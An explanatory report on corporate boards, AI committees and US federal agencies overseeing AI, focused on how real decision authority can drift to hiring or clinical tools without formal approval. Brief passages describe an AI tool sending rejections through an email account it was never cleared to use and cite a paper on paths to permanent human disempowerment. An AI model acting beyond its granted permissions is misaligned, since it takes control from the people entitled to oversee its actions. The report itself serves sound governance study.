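# How boards and committees oversee AI deployment, and why they can miss a gradual transfer of decision authority

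## What does it mean for decision authority to pass to an AI system?

Many companies, hospitals, public agencies and AI developers have a board or committee whose job is to approve, monitor or stop the organisation's use of AI. Such an oversight body approves a system for a stated purpose, often decision support, where the system advises and a person decides. The choices that person was meant to make can come to follow the system's output, even though no meeting decided that they should and the paperwork stays the same. How often this happens and whether boards miss it are empirical questions, but answering them first requires a clear definition of the change.

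*How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025), a management article from the London School of Innovation (LSI), describes a scenario in which a recruitment team starts using a tool to rank job applicants "for convenience". Hiring managers still choose whom to interview, but over time their shortlists come to match the top of the ranking and they stop challenging the order. The article names no firm where this happened.

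An AI system can shape a decision even when a person keeps the final say. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States in late 2025. The recruiters believed that they had the final say, but they also described generative AI defining job qualifications, writing interview rubrics and summarising conversations with candidates. AI therefore produced most of the material on which they based their decisions. Interviews with a small group of volunteers cannot show how many hires would have gone differently without the software. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, cites an experiment that comes closer to measuring this effect. People who received recommendations from a racially biased AI picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, though they were free to pick others, while people without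 AI help chose across groups at equal rates.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In ordinary organizations, one party can hold the first while another holds the second. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose, yet none of them has lost a formal right to decide. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) brought the distinction into AI research, where one question was whether a robot has an incentive to give a human the information needed to use an off switch well.

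The core of the 1997 model is small. A principal holds the formal right to choose among several projects, and an agent makes proposals. At the start the projects all look alike, and at least one is bad enough that neither party wants to pick blind. The principal puts in some effort and learns what every project is worth with probability E. The agent does the same and succeeds with probability e. Three things can then happen:

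- The principal knows the options. She picks the one she prefers, whatever the agent proposed.
- The principal does not know, but the agent does. She approves the agent's proposal, because it beats both guessing and doing nothing.
- Neither knows, and no project goes ahead.

The agent's choice prevails only in the second case, so its probability is

(1 − E) × e

Suppose the ranking tool is the agent, the hiring manager is the principal, and e is 0.9. If the manager studies half of the cases well enough to judge them, E is 0.5, and the tool's choice prevails with probability (1 − 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.45. If the manager then gets busier or comes to trust the tool, and E falls to 0.05, that probability rises to (1 − 0.05) × 0.9 = 0.855. The tool now settles nearly twice as many cases, although the rules and the manager's job description are unchanged and the manager can still reject any name on the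 list.

Holding e at 0.9 simplifies Aghion and Tirole's model, in which the agent is a person who works harder when the boss interferes less. In their model e rises as E falls, so the agent's share of decisions can grow even more. With the simplest effort cost (quadratic, with the agent's benefit set to 1), e equals 1 − E, and the same fall in E takes the agent's share from 0.25 to about 0.90. A fixed e suits software fairly well, because a ranking tool's effort doesn't depend on how closely it is supervised. With AI, the human's effort changes instead. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a human and an AI working for the same principal. In this version, the human puts in less effort as the AI gets better, even where the human keeps the right to decide.

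The principal's loss also depends on what Aghion and Tirole call congruence, written α, which is the fraction of her best possible payoff that she gets when the agent's favourite project goes ahead. Her expected payoff, as a share of that best payoff and before subtracting the cost of her own effort, is E + (1 − E)eα. If α is 1, the fall in E from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers her expected payoff from 0.95 to 0.905, a loss that the hours saved may justify. If α is 0.5, the same shift in real authority lowers it from 0.725 to about 0.48.

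In the model, an informed principal may well prefer exactly what the agent proposed, so approval records alone do not show whether the principal was informed. A manager who approves 95 rankings in 100 could be reading every file and agreeing, or reading none.

### The steps from advice to action

For decades, people have graded how far decisions are handed from humans to machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely. It adopts a newer five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which sorts AI agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. For a committee that wants to know who settles a decision, four coarser levels are enough.

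| Step | What the hiring tool would do | What happens if the manager does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Extracts qualifications and experience from each application | The applications wait |
| Recommending | Ranks the applicants and proposes ten for interview | The applications wait |
| Deciding unless stopped | Rejects everyone outside the top ten after two days unless the manager objects | The rejections go out |
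| Acting alone | Rejects and invites at once, and keeps a log | The letters have already gone |

The important change is between the second row and the third. In the first two rows, a decision is delayed if the manager is inattentive, whereas from the third row on, the tool's choice takes effect. Aghion and Tirole describe a version of the third row, "contingent delegation", in which the agent starts a project without prior approval and the principal can halt it afterwards at some cost. The principal steps in only when the loss exceeds that cost, so she knowingly lets smaller errors stand.

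Systems in the lower rows are already in use in health care. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review of systems that monitor patients outside hospital, distinguishes alerts, which can leave responsibility with clinicians, from systems that prompt medication or escalate a crisis, which it says redistribute authority within care. Of 14 systems that proposed or prepared an action for a human to authorise, one lacked governance documentation. Of eight that acted themselves, two had no identifiable governance mechanism. Eight is a very small number, and a missing document does not prove that nobody approved the system.

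A scale like this describes how a system is designed to work. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. They argue that developers can set it deliberately, so that even a very capable agent may have to consult someone before each action. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), on supply chains, distinguishes the decisions an agent may make from how independently it makes them in practice. A system can therefore stay on the recommending row in every document while working like one on a lower row.

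The quality of the approval keeps it on that row. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI, approval has substance only when the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and has real power to override the recommendation or escalate it. Otherwise, the checkpoint risks becoming a formality. The framework adds that whoever controls which evidence and alternatives reach the decision-maker can shape a decision without any approval rights. Real authority can therefore move even on the informing row, roughly as the recruiters described in the interviews by Surati and colleagues.

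*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), which separates the kinds of authority in high-risk automated systems, does not count an output as authority if nothing downstream uses it. For example, a ranking that managers ignore has no authority, however good it is.

### Who receives the authority?

Saying "the AI decides" can obscure who has received the authority, which could be any of several parties. Suppose the hiring tool scores applicants from 0 to 100, and an analyst in the personnel department sets it to pass on only those above 70. If the analyst raises the threshold to 80, the managers no longer see applicants who score between 70 and 80. The analyst has then made a decision about who gets an interview, though the organisation may never have meant to give the analyst that power. LSI makes the same point about the score thresholds that send a case to human review, arguing that setting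 them is a governance choice even though it looks like a technical preference.

The vendor of an AI model also influences the decisions made with it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes three levels of control over a commercial language model. The vendor sets its values in training, the organisation configures prompts and workflows, and the user asks questions and applies judgement. The organisation can adjust the second and third levels but cannot loosen the constraints set by the first, an arrangement Park calls "stacked delegation". To test whether the first level matters, Park compared versions of an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from before and after alignment training, the stage at which a developer steers a model towards values such as safety and honesty. Across 20 two-option business scenarios, the version with alignment training was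 substantially less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. The scenarios were artificial, and a safety-minded buyer would want some of that rigidity. But a company that relies on such a model adopts some of the vendor's priorities, whether or not anyone in the company has examined them.

*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) goes further, arguing that an AI agent has no ambition of its own and is therefore a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on. On this view, real authority always rests with a person, usually one whom nobody is scrutinising. That fits the analyst's threshold well, but it fits a trained model less well, because neither the vendor nor the analyst decided that one particular applicant should rank below another, and possibly neither could have predicted it. Where an outcome follows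 from patterns in a model that no one chose or checked, it makes sense to say that the system itself holds the real authority, even though it cannot answer for the result.

An organisation can take back control of a threshold from an analyst by changing a setting and a policy, but it can usually only accept, work around or replace what the vendor built in.

### Chosen and unchosen transfers

A de facto authority transfer occurs when real authority shifts to an AI system, or to the people who configure it, without approval from anyone with formal authority.

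One way decision authority can pass to an AI system is through approved delegation. A bank's committee may resolve that software will settle all card disputes under a certain sum, and the software then decides those disputes because the committee was entitled to give it that authority. The amount of authority need not be fixed. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a policy that uses statistical learning to continuously adjust how much authority an AI model has. Under such a policy, the model's authority might grow a great deal between two board meetings, but it would do so under a rule that the organisation had adopted.

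A de facto transfer of decision authority differs from a system exceeding its permissions. If a hiring tool sends rejection letters through an email account it was never cleared to use, that is a breach, and access controls or logs may catch it. In a de facto transfer, the tool stays within its permissions. It still produces rankings as it did a year ago, but people use them differently.

Some cases fall between these. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which sorts 695 failures in people's dealings with AI agents, puts 44 of them under "overextension of delegated authority", where a permission stays available after the conditions for it have changed and nobody renews or narrows it. Someone did approve the original grant. Whether that approval covers the present use is exactly what is in doubt. (The 44 are a share of collected failures, so they give no rate for AI use in general.)

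A harder objection is that the managers in the hiring example did choose. Each had the formal right to pick candidates and decided, file after file, to go along with the ranking. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal also defers, and for her it is the best available move. But the power to decide about a candidate is separate from the power to reassign that decision. The science-team framework treats changing an authorisation rule as a separate action over which someone must hold authority, and *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* likewise distinguishes approving a single request from controlling the rule behind it. A manager who defers on one file is exercising the power to decide about that candidate. When every manager in a department defers on every file, they have in effect reassigned the decision, which probably none of them had the power to do. There is no sharp line between the two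 cases, so any oversight body that wants to apply the definition will have to decide how much deference counts as reassignment.

A transfer of decision authority is not necessarily harmful. In the model by Athey and colleagues, if the AI finds the principal's best option often enough, relative to how closely the human's preferences match the principal's, it is always right to give the AI the final decision. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that human intervention can make the result worse when the material is too complex for the user to follow. In an experiment reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review 44 résumés each, with AI help of randomly varied quality, and scored their choices against measured mathematical ability. Recruiters with the better AI made less effort and were less accurate than those with the worse one. But while experienced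 recruiters improved on the weaker AI by thinking independently, the same habit made their results worse when the AI was perfect, so deferring to that AI was the right policy.

Not every transfer of decision authority is hard to undo. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list the transfer of consequential authority as the first stage on a path to permanent human disempowerment. But they argue that delegation alone is not enough to cause it, since people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

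A hiring department could do better after its managers stopped questioning an AI tool's ranking of candidates. If a committee had been asked to approve this, it might have granted the tool the authority it already had. But it would also have had to say which jobs the grant covered, who would answer for a bad rejection, and what change in the tool should prompt another review. Without that decision, the ranking has the same influence and nobody has settled any of those things.

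## Who oversees AI deployment, and what can each body decide?

In a large US company, a tool that ranks job applicants would involve several groups before and after its launch, each with different rights over it. The table shows a typical arrangement, but meeting schedules and powers vary because the law leaves much of this to the company.

| Layer | Who belongs to it | How often it meets | What it can usually do |
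|---|---|---|---|
| Operating staff | Hiring managers and others who use the tool | Daily work | Accept or reject single outputs, report faults |
| Management AI committee | Executives and specialists from technology, security, legal and the business units | Often monthly, or when a proposal arrives | Approve, refuse or attach conditions to a use |
| Risk and compliance | Full-time specialists | Continuous work | Advise, and veto where company policy allows it |
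| Internal audit | Staff auditors who report to the audit committee | Follows a yearly plan | Examine and report, with no power to approve or stop |
| Board committee | A few directors, mostly from outside the company | About quarterly | Question executives, review policy, recommend action to the board |
| Full board | All directors | Several times a year | Approve or stop any system, or replace the executives responsible |

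The management AI committee usually makes the decision that matters most for a ranking tool, because it considers one proposed use at a time and can refuse it. Such groups have become common. *Artificial intelligence (AI) revisited* (2025), a survey of governance staff at 80 public companies by the accounting firm Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance, found that just over half of those who answered said a cross-functional working group had primary responsibility for AI, up from 40% in 2023. Respondents could pick several answers, and similar shares named technology departments. But the question gave design, development and testing as examples of responsibility, so the answers don't show how many of these groups can reject a system, and some may be approving their own work.

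Internal audit takes no part in the approval, so it is free to criticise the result. In the same survey, about a fifth of respondents listed internal audit review among their company's AI safeguards, up from 8% in 2023. Many others didn't know what safeguards their company had, so the true share could be higher.

Directors have the widest powers but the least contact with any one system. At companies worth more than $10 billion, 70% of respondents said their boards or committees discussed AI as needed, 7% said quarterly, and none said at every regular board meeting. Discussion was somewhat more regular at companies worth between $2 billion and $10 billion, where 17% said quarterly and 13% said at every regular meeting. These answers are from early 2025, and many boards have probably given AI more attention since.

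### Audit committee, technology committee or full board

Boards that assign AI oversight to a committee most often choose the audit committee, partly because many boards have few others. *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that nearly half of the companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers most of the US stock market, have three or fewer committees, typically audit, pay and nominating. S&P 500 companies, which are larger, most often have four.

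An audit committee suits the job in some ways, because it meets around each set of quarterly accounts, hears directly from internal audit, and has members who are used to asking whether a control works. But it is also busy. EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) covers 80 of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, and in 78% of them the audit committee oversees cybersecurity too. Risk Management Magazine's *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?* (2026) warns that the committee's focus on risk might leave other strategic aspects of AI without enough attention. Such a committee could ask for years about discrimination claims and data leaks from a tool that ranks candidates without asking whether managers still choose the candidates.

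A technology committee has more time for questions about how a system works and what the company wants from it. *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026), written by two EY employees, reports that 17% of S&P 500 boards have such a committee, up from 15% in 2022 and 10% in 2018. *Proxy Season Trends & Takeaways* (Morrison, 2025) gives EY's 2025 figure as 13%. Unless the share dipped and recovered, the two counts probably use different data or definitions. By either count, most S&P 500 boards don't have a technology committee.

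The existence of a technology committee doesn't determine what it reviews. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* compares how three companies described their AI oversight in their 2025 proxy statements, the documents sent to shareholders before the annual meeting. Citigroup's technology committee reviews trends that may affect strategy, including AI, and information from management about its generative AI policies. A committee could do both without ever discussing a particular hiring tool.

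If the full board oversees AI, every director hears the same discussion and the board can order a change at the same meeting. But it has to fit AI in alongside all its other work. Some companies combine full-board and committee oversight. At Lockheed Martin, the full board keeps primary oversight, while the audit committee covers AI in finance and accounting, another committee covers AI in classified programmes, and the governance committee oversees a sustainability plan that includes ethics training for AI developers. A tool that ranks job applicants doesn't obviously belong to any of those committees, so on this description it would stay with the full board. Risk Management Magazine describes an insurer that divided technology oversight by type of decision, with risk going to one committee, investment to a second and acquisitions to a third. If a tool bought as an investment were later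 found to be a risk, responsibility for it would have to move to another committee.

These mandates are also loosely worded. Meta's privacy and product compliance committee is responsible for "overseeing" AI development and implementation, and Citigroup's committee "reviews" and oversees AI. None of the wording Wenger quotes gives a committee the right to approve or halt a particular system. A committee's charter could settle whether it has that right, and 49% of the US investors surveyed by Wenger's firm, Glass Lewis, wanted AI oversight written into a charter or similar document. EY found that committees other than audit were more likely to have AI in their charter, and that companies described those committees' work more fully. That may reflect better oversight or only better drafting, because the figures don't measure which type of committee catches more problems.

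### Why the disclosure counts differ

Recent counts of how many US boards disclose oversight of AI range from 6% to 54%. ISS-Corporate's *Artificial Intelligence and Governance* (2026) gives the lowest figure, 6% of the Russell 3000, and a much higher one for the S&P 500. ISS, which advises investors on how to vote their shares, found in March 2026 that 245 of 3,048 US companies, or 8%, disclosed board-level oversight of AI (*Mind the Governance Gap*, 2026). Its competitor Glass Lewis found the highest figure, 54%, in the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100.

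| Source | Companies | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| ISS | 3,048 in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500, data from January 2026 | 8%: board-level oversight |
| ISS-Corporate | Russell 3000, 2025 | 6%: board oversight |
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500, 2025 | 22%: board oversight |
| EY | 80 of the Fortune 100, filings up to July 2025 | 48%: AI as part of the board's risk oversight; 40%: a responsible committee |
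| Wenger | S&P 100, proxy statements for 2025 | 54%: oversight by the full board or a committee |

Company size explains much of the range. If ISS-Corporate's 6% describes the companies outside the S&P 500, then the total is about 263 companies: 110 in the S&P 500 (22% of 500) and about 153 outside it (6% of 2,548). That is 8.6% of all 3,048 companies, close to the figure ISS reports. The S&P 100 and the Fortune 100 contain only the largest companies, which have more committees, more lawyers and more investors asking questions.

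Counts of board oversight also depend on how oversight is defined. ISS's older *Roughly 15 Percent of Large U.S. Companies Disclose Board Oversight of AI* reports that only 1.6% of the S&P 500, or eight companies, explicitly assigned AI to the full board or a committee. The figure in the title is about nine times as high because it is based on looser evidence. EY's two figures differ for a similar reason, since a company can list AI among the risks its board watches without assigning it to a committee.

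The counts can also become badly out of date within a single proxy season. In EY's sample, the share naming a responsible committee rose from 11% in 2024 to 40% in 2025.

All of these figures measure what companies chose to publish. In notes to its 2024 figures, EY warns that a company may do something it doesn't disclose. ISS therefore goes too far when it infers, from the 9% of companies with a published AI policy, that most of the market is adopting AI in a "policy vacuum". In Deloitte's 2025 survey, which asked companies directly, 70% of 54 respondents said that their company had an AI policy. Those companies were mostly large and belong to a society for people who work on governance, so they aren't typical, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 9% and 70%.

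### A named committee and working oversight

Disclosure can also mislead in the other direction. Of the S&P 100 companies, 54 disclosed board oversight of AI and 45 disclosed an AI policy, but only 28 disclosed both, so 26 disclosed board oversight but no policy. In EY's sample, 40% of companies named a committee, 16% gave any information about how management reports to the board on AI, and 9% mentioned how often. For cybersecurity, where some disclosure is now compulsory, 100% gave information about reporting to the board and 99% mentioned how often it happens. The filings don't show whether companies that omit these details for AI have good reporting arrangements or none.

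Committee members are in a better position to judge. Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report*, a joint project with the Center for Audit Quality, draws on nearly 250 responses from audit committee members and chairs, 82% of whom described their oversight of AI governance as emerging or limited (Cohn, *Audit committees focusing on emerging risks like AI*, September 2026). These are self-assessments, and "emerging" could cover anything from a committee with a good new process to one that has held a single discussion. Similarly, 57% of the outside audit partners in Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI* (2026) listed AI governance among the biggest challenges for audit committees, ahead of cybersecurity at 51%.

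Boards' limited AI expertise is part of the difficulty. ISS found at least one director with specialised AI skills at 16% of its 3,048 companies, and two or more at about 4%. Of the roughly 600 directors who answered PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 71% said their board needed stronger AI skills to oversee well.

In the same survey, directors chose up to three AI risks that most concerned them, and 35% picked overreliance on AI outputs that weakens human judgement. It ranked third, behind cybersecurity, data and intellectual property risks (69%) and investment without clear returns (44%). These directors are worried about something close to a de facto transfer of authority to software. Whether they can recognise one in their own company depends on which systems and facts management shows them.

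### Federal agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum also known by its number, M-25-21, sets out who may do what with AI in US federal agencies. The director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, issued it in April 2025. It gave each large agency 90 days to convene an AI governance board, though an existing body could do the job.

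The agency's second-in-command, or an official of similar rank, chairs the board. The vice-chair is the Chief AI Officer, a senior official whom every agency must appoint. Other members come from technology, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, legal, privacy, and civil rights and civil liberties offices. The board is supposed to "coordinate and govern" the agency's use of AI. But the memorandum sets no meeting schedule and doesn't explicitly authorize the board to approve, veto or stop a system.

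Individual officials hold most of those powers. Suppose an agency wants software to screen job applicants. The memorandum presumes that such a use is "high-impact" when the output serves as a principal basis for a decision. The label brings a series of duties:

1. The agency tests the software and writes an impact assessment before launch.
2. A reviewer inside the agency who had no part in developing the software comments on the assessment.
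3. An accountable official, at the lowest appropriate level, signs to accept the risk.
4. After launch, the agency monitors the system and repeats the assessment on a schedule and after any significant modification.
5. If the use doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely discontinue it.

The definition of high-impact AI fits decision support unusually well because a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. An agency therefore can't escape the duties just by putting a manager at the end of the process. The memorandum also recognises that AI can create risks when the people involved don't know how far it influenced them. It leaves open who would notice if an output became a principal basis for decisions only after launch.

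The Chief AI Officer has the clearest power to act on such a discovery. The officer may at any time revisit a finding that a use is not high-impact, and so bring that use under the minimum practices. The officer may also waive one of those practices in writing, but must certify each year that the waiver is still valid and may revoke it whenever necessary. Responsibility for waivers cannot be delegated to anyone more junior. The officer can also allow a small, time-limited pilot without the full set of practices, and so has considerable influence over which AI uses start and which continue.

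Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that this arrangement keeps the testing, impact assessments, monitoring and waiver process from the Biden administration's rules. But the earlier memorandum required an independent evaluation by the Chief AI Officer or an advisory board, and Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, notes that any uninvolved reviewer within the agency can now do it. The review can therefore happen further from the people who could order a system stopped.

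Agencies have filled in the details differently, as Langevin's comparison of four compliance plans shows. At the General Services Administration, which runs shared services for the government, a waiver request goes to both the Chief AI Officer and a board of senior leaders. The Department of Homeland Security leaves waivers to its Chief AI Officer, who coordinates with other officials. The Department of Labor expects no waivers and has no set process for them beyond its impact assessments. A small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C. also expects none, and was still writing its procedures. Some Chief AI Officers have their own expert staff, while others do the job temporarily or alongside unrelated work. An official with no one to look for decisions that need reopening can make much less use of the right to reopen any decision at any time.

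Agencies may not fully carry out the rules. Langevin cites a 2023 study of federal AI governance in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions that earlier laws and orders had required. Agencies may have taken some of the unverified actions, but an outsider couldn't rely on that.

### Hospitals under the federal rule

The memorandum also covers the national network of hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Its list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. Langevin describes one such VA programme, REACH VET, which uses predictive models to find veterans at elevated risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them.

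Formally, REACH VET only informs clinicians, who decide whether to call a veteran and what to offer. But if busy clinicians come to contact only the veterans the model flags, it also determines who doesn't get a call. Langevin worries about both incorrect flags and missed patients. Missed patients are harder to find after launch, because a reviewer who checks the flagged cases will see the false alarms but not the patients who were never flagged.

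The VA could catch this after launch if it carries out its duties with that error in mind. It must monitor for changes in the context of use as well as in the software, and it must train and periodically assess the people who act on the output. It must also conduct periodic human review, though only "where feasible". The agency decides how often to do so and what standard to apply.

The governance board is not guaranteed to have clinical knowledge, because none of the offices that must always have a seat is clinical. Doctors and nurses could join under the requirement to include, when relevant, officials who implement AI in the programmes, and the board may consult outside experts. A hospital's own AI committee would normally be closer to the wards than a department-wide board, and so better placed to see whether staff still question a score. The memorandum does not cover private hospitals.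 Their own policies largely determine what their committees may approve and whether those committees can withdraw a system that doctors have come to depend on.

### The power to approve and the power to reopen

People seek approval for a system because they want to use it and can't start without permission. Usually, no one has a similar reason to ask for an approval to be reopened. The hiring manager who now follows the ranking on every file, for example, already has a working tool and wants nothing from the committee. The system will be reviewed again only if a rule requires it or someone with the right to reopen the case goes looking for it.

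| Who | Power to approve a system | Power to reopen the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Management AI committee | Usually has it for individual uses | Depends on its charter, and on someone bringing the system back |
| Board committee | Seldom approves single systems | Can ask management for a review; a right to order a halt is rarely explicit |
| Full board | Has it, but seldom uses it for one tool | Has it at any meeting, if directors know there is something to reopen |
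| Federal official who accepts the risk | Signs before a high-impact use begins | Reassessment on a schedule and after significant modifications |
| Federal Chief AI Officer | Certifies pilots and grants waivers | Can reclassify a use as high-impact or revoke a waiver at any time |
| Federal AI governance board | Not stated in M-25-21; agencies may add a role, as with waivers at the General Services Administration | Not stated in M-25-21 |

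## Which AI uses and what information reach the overseers?

A committee can reopen an approval only for a system it has heard of. In an organisation that keeps an AI inventory, a list of its AI systems with each one's purpose and risk level, that usually means a system somebody put on the list. For a hiring tool in a large company, the process might look like this:

1. Someone in the personnel department wants the tool and fills in a form about what it does, what data it uses, whom it affects and whether a person makes the final decision.
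2. A risk specialist assigns a risk level on the basis of those answers.
3. A high-risk use goes to the management AI committee, while a low-risk use gets a quick check or automatic approval.
4. The use goes on the inventory, with its purpose as the form described it.

Some sorting of AI uses is hard to avoid. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), a guide for directors from a firm that sells AI consulting and assurance, warns that a single process for every use creates bottlenecks. It suggests sorting by criteria such as sensitive data, exposure outside the company and autonomous action. But the answers used to sort a tool come from a person who wants it, before anyone has worked with it. A description such as "The tool ranks applicants and a manager decides" may be true when it is written and stop being true as people use the tool.

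### Tools that stay off the list

Some uses never appear on the form. An employee can paste résumés into a chatbot without telling anyone. A vendor can add a ranking feature to recruitment software that the company bought years ago, without a new purchase to prompt a review. PwC advises boards to expect an inventory that includes systems the company built, AI inside third-party software, and tools that employees use.

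An inventory can also list a product but omit its most important use. The recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed used generative AI to define job qualifications and write interview rubrics. An inventory entry that reads "drafting and summarising" would cover both tasks, but a committee reading it would not learn that AI was helping to set the hiring criteria. The problem grows with the number of users, because no single entry can describe everything that thousands of people do with a chatbot. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a White House budget official said that more than three quarters of large US agencies had reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

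Definitions of AI also exclude some uses. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, from the law firm Wiley, quotes a federal definition of "AI system" that excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. This means agencies don't have to register every spelling checker, but the exclusion also covers word processors that may now summarise job applications. For 2025, some agencies published a separate list of the commercial AI products they use, which partly fills the gap.

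The federal inventory is a good public test of how complete such lists are. Agencies must update it at least once a year and publish it, although Vought's memorandum exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. FedScoop puts the increase at nearly 70%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100, so the two outlets must have used different counts for 2024.

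Part of the growth is only better reporting. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much and that it had started to include research and development. Most of the added systems were therefore probably running, or at least in development, before they were listed. The Justice Department said its own 2025 inventory was incomplete, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, had already found incomplete entries in the inventories for fiscal year 2022. However, more agencies now take part. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 21 in 2023 and 41 in 2025.

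New York City has a similar problem. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) covers a follow-up audit by the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli. As of April 2026, the city still had no complete inventory of AI tools across its agencies. It relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some of its risk assessments were voluntary. The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools, but that list could still be missing an unknown number of others.

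Because of these gaps, a board can't treat the inventory as a count of the places where AI affects decisions. The gaps don't show that any unlisted system had taken over a decision, and NASA says most of its AI is still in research.

### Rules that depend on how much the output decides

Each use on the list then needs a risk level, and several laws base that level on how far the AI's output determines a decision. Under the memorandum, US agencies apply the "principal basis" test for high-impact AI and presume that hiring tools meet it. An official can still find that a particular hiring tool doesn't meet the definition, but must document the finding for the agency's Chief AI Officer. According to a footnote, AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself.

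Agencies declared this kind of exception for 110 AI uses in the 2025 inventory, according to FedScoop. They labelled 12% of all uses (about 430) high-impact, roughly four for every exception. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many of the exceptions relied on the "principal basis" wording, which she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, and thought it would be much easier to establish whether AI is part of the decision process at all.

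Agencies also have a practical reason to prefer the lower label. They had to bring high-impact uses up to the minimum standards by April 2026 or stop them. Before that deadline, MeriTalk reported that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a finished impact assessment. Around the deadline, several agencies revised their inventories, and some removed high-impact labels. Those changes may have been honest corrections, but an outsider can't tell because the inventory doesn't show how staff work with the tool.

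*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) has since given agencies a more demanding reading of the test. Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the federal civil service, issued the guidance in August 2026. It describes the test as "functional, not formal". A use is high-impact if officials in practice ratify AI outputs without independently reviewing the underlying record, even if the procedure includes a human review step. This comes very close to describing a de facto transfer of authority.

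The guidance also describes when Kupor's office would typically not treat a ranking tool as high-impact, even if AI generates the scores. Each score must trace back to the agency's own scoring plan and the applicant's answers. An authorised official must review the application, including the documents behind any AI summary, and justify the result from those documents. The official should be able to reach the same result from the source documents alone.

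But an official who reads every application in full saves much less time, and the same guidance urges agencies to adopt AI partly to cut the average hiring time to 80 days. The evidence of independent review is also mostly paperwork. Kupor anticipates the crudest failure, where an official's written reasons merely restate the AI's, but an official who paraphrased them and added a page reference would be harder to catch. For résumé screening, the guidance calls for sampling to check that the output is accurate, but accurate output doesn't show whether anyone read the applications.

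Kupor's template for declaring a use not high-impact includes a commitment to revisit the finding if the tool or workflow changes materially, or if tests or audits show that human review isn't working as documented. The guidance also treats a new purpose as a new use. An agency that builds a tool to study past hiring in aggregate needs a fresh assessment if it then uses the results to judge one applicant. Both provisions are useful, but the template is optional and someone has to notice the change.

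The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses a related test. It lists recruitment among its high-risk areas, but Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify if it performs only a preparatory task for an assessment, which could include translating application documents or making them searchable. The provider (the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name) makes this judgement and must document it.

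A tool that scores applicants on their likely performance couldn't use the exemption, however carefully managers read the files, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. A simple tool that customers rely on heavily is a harder case. Suppose a provider sells software that only extracts qualifications from résumés, and an employer starts rejecting everyone for whom it finds no degree. The provider's description of the task as preparatory may still be accurate, even though the extraction now determines who gets an interview.

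### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, puts the same judgement in the hands of employers. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions in hiring and promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that description if the employer does any of the following with its score, ranking or similar output:

- relies on it alone;
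- gives it more weight than any other single criterion;
- uses it to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence had reached.

An employer with a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences in outcome by sex and by race or ethnicity. It must also publish a summary and notify applicants. SHRM, the professional association for human resources staff, reports that an earlier version of the law would have covered most such tools, but that the city narrowed it late in drafting.

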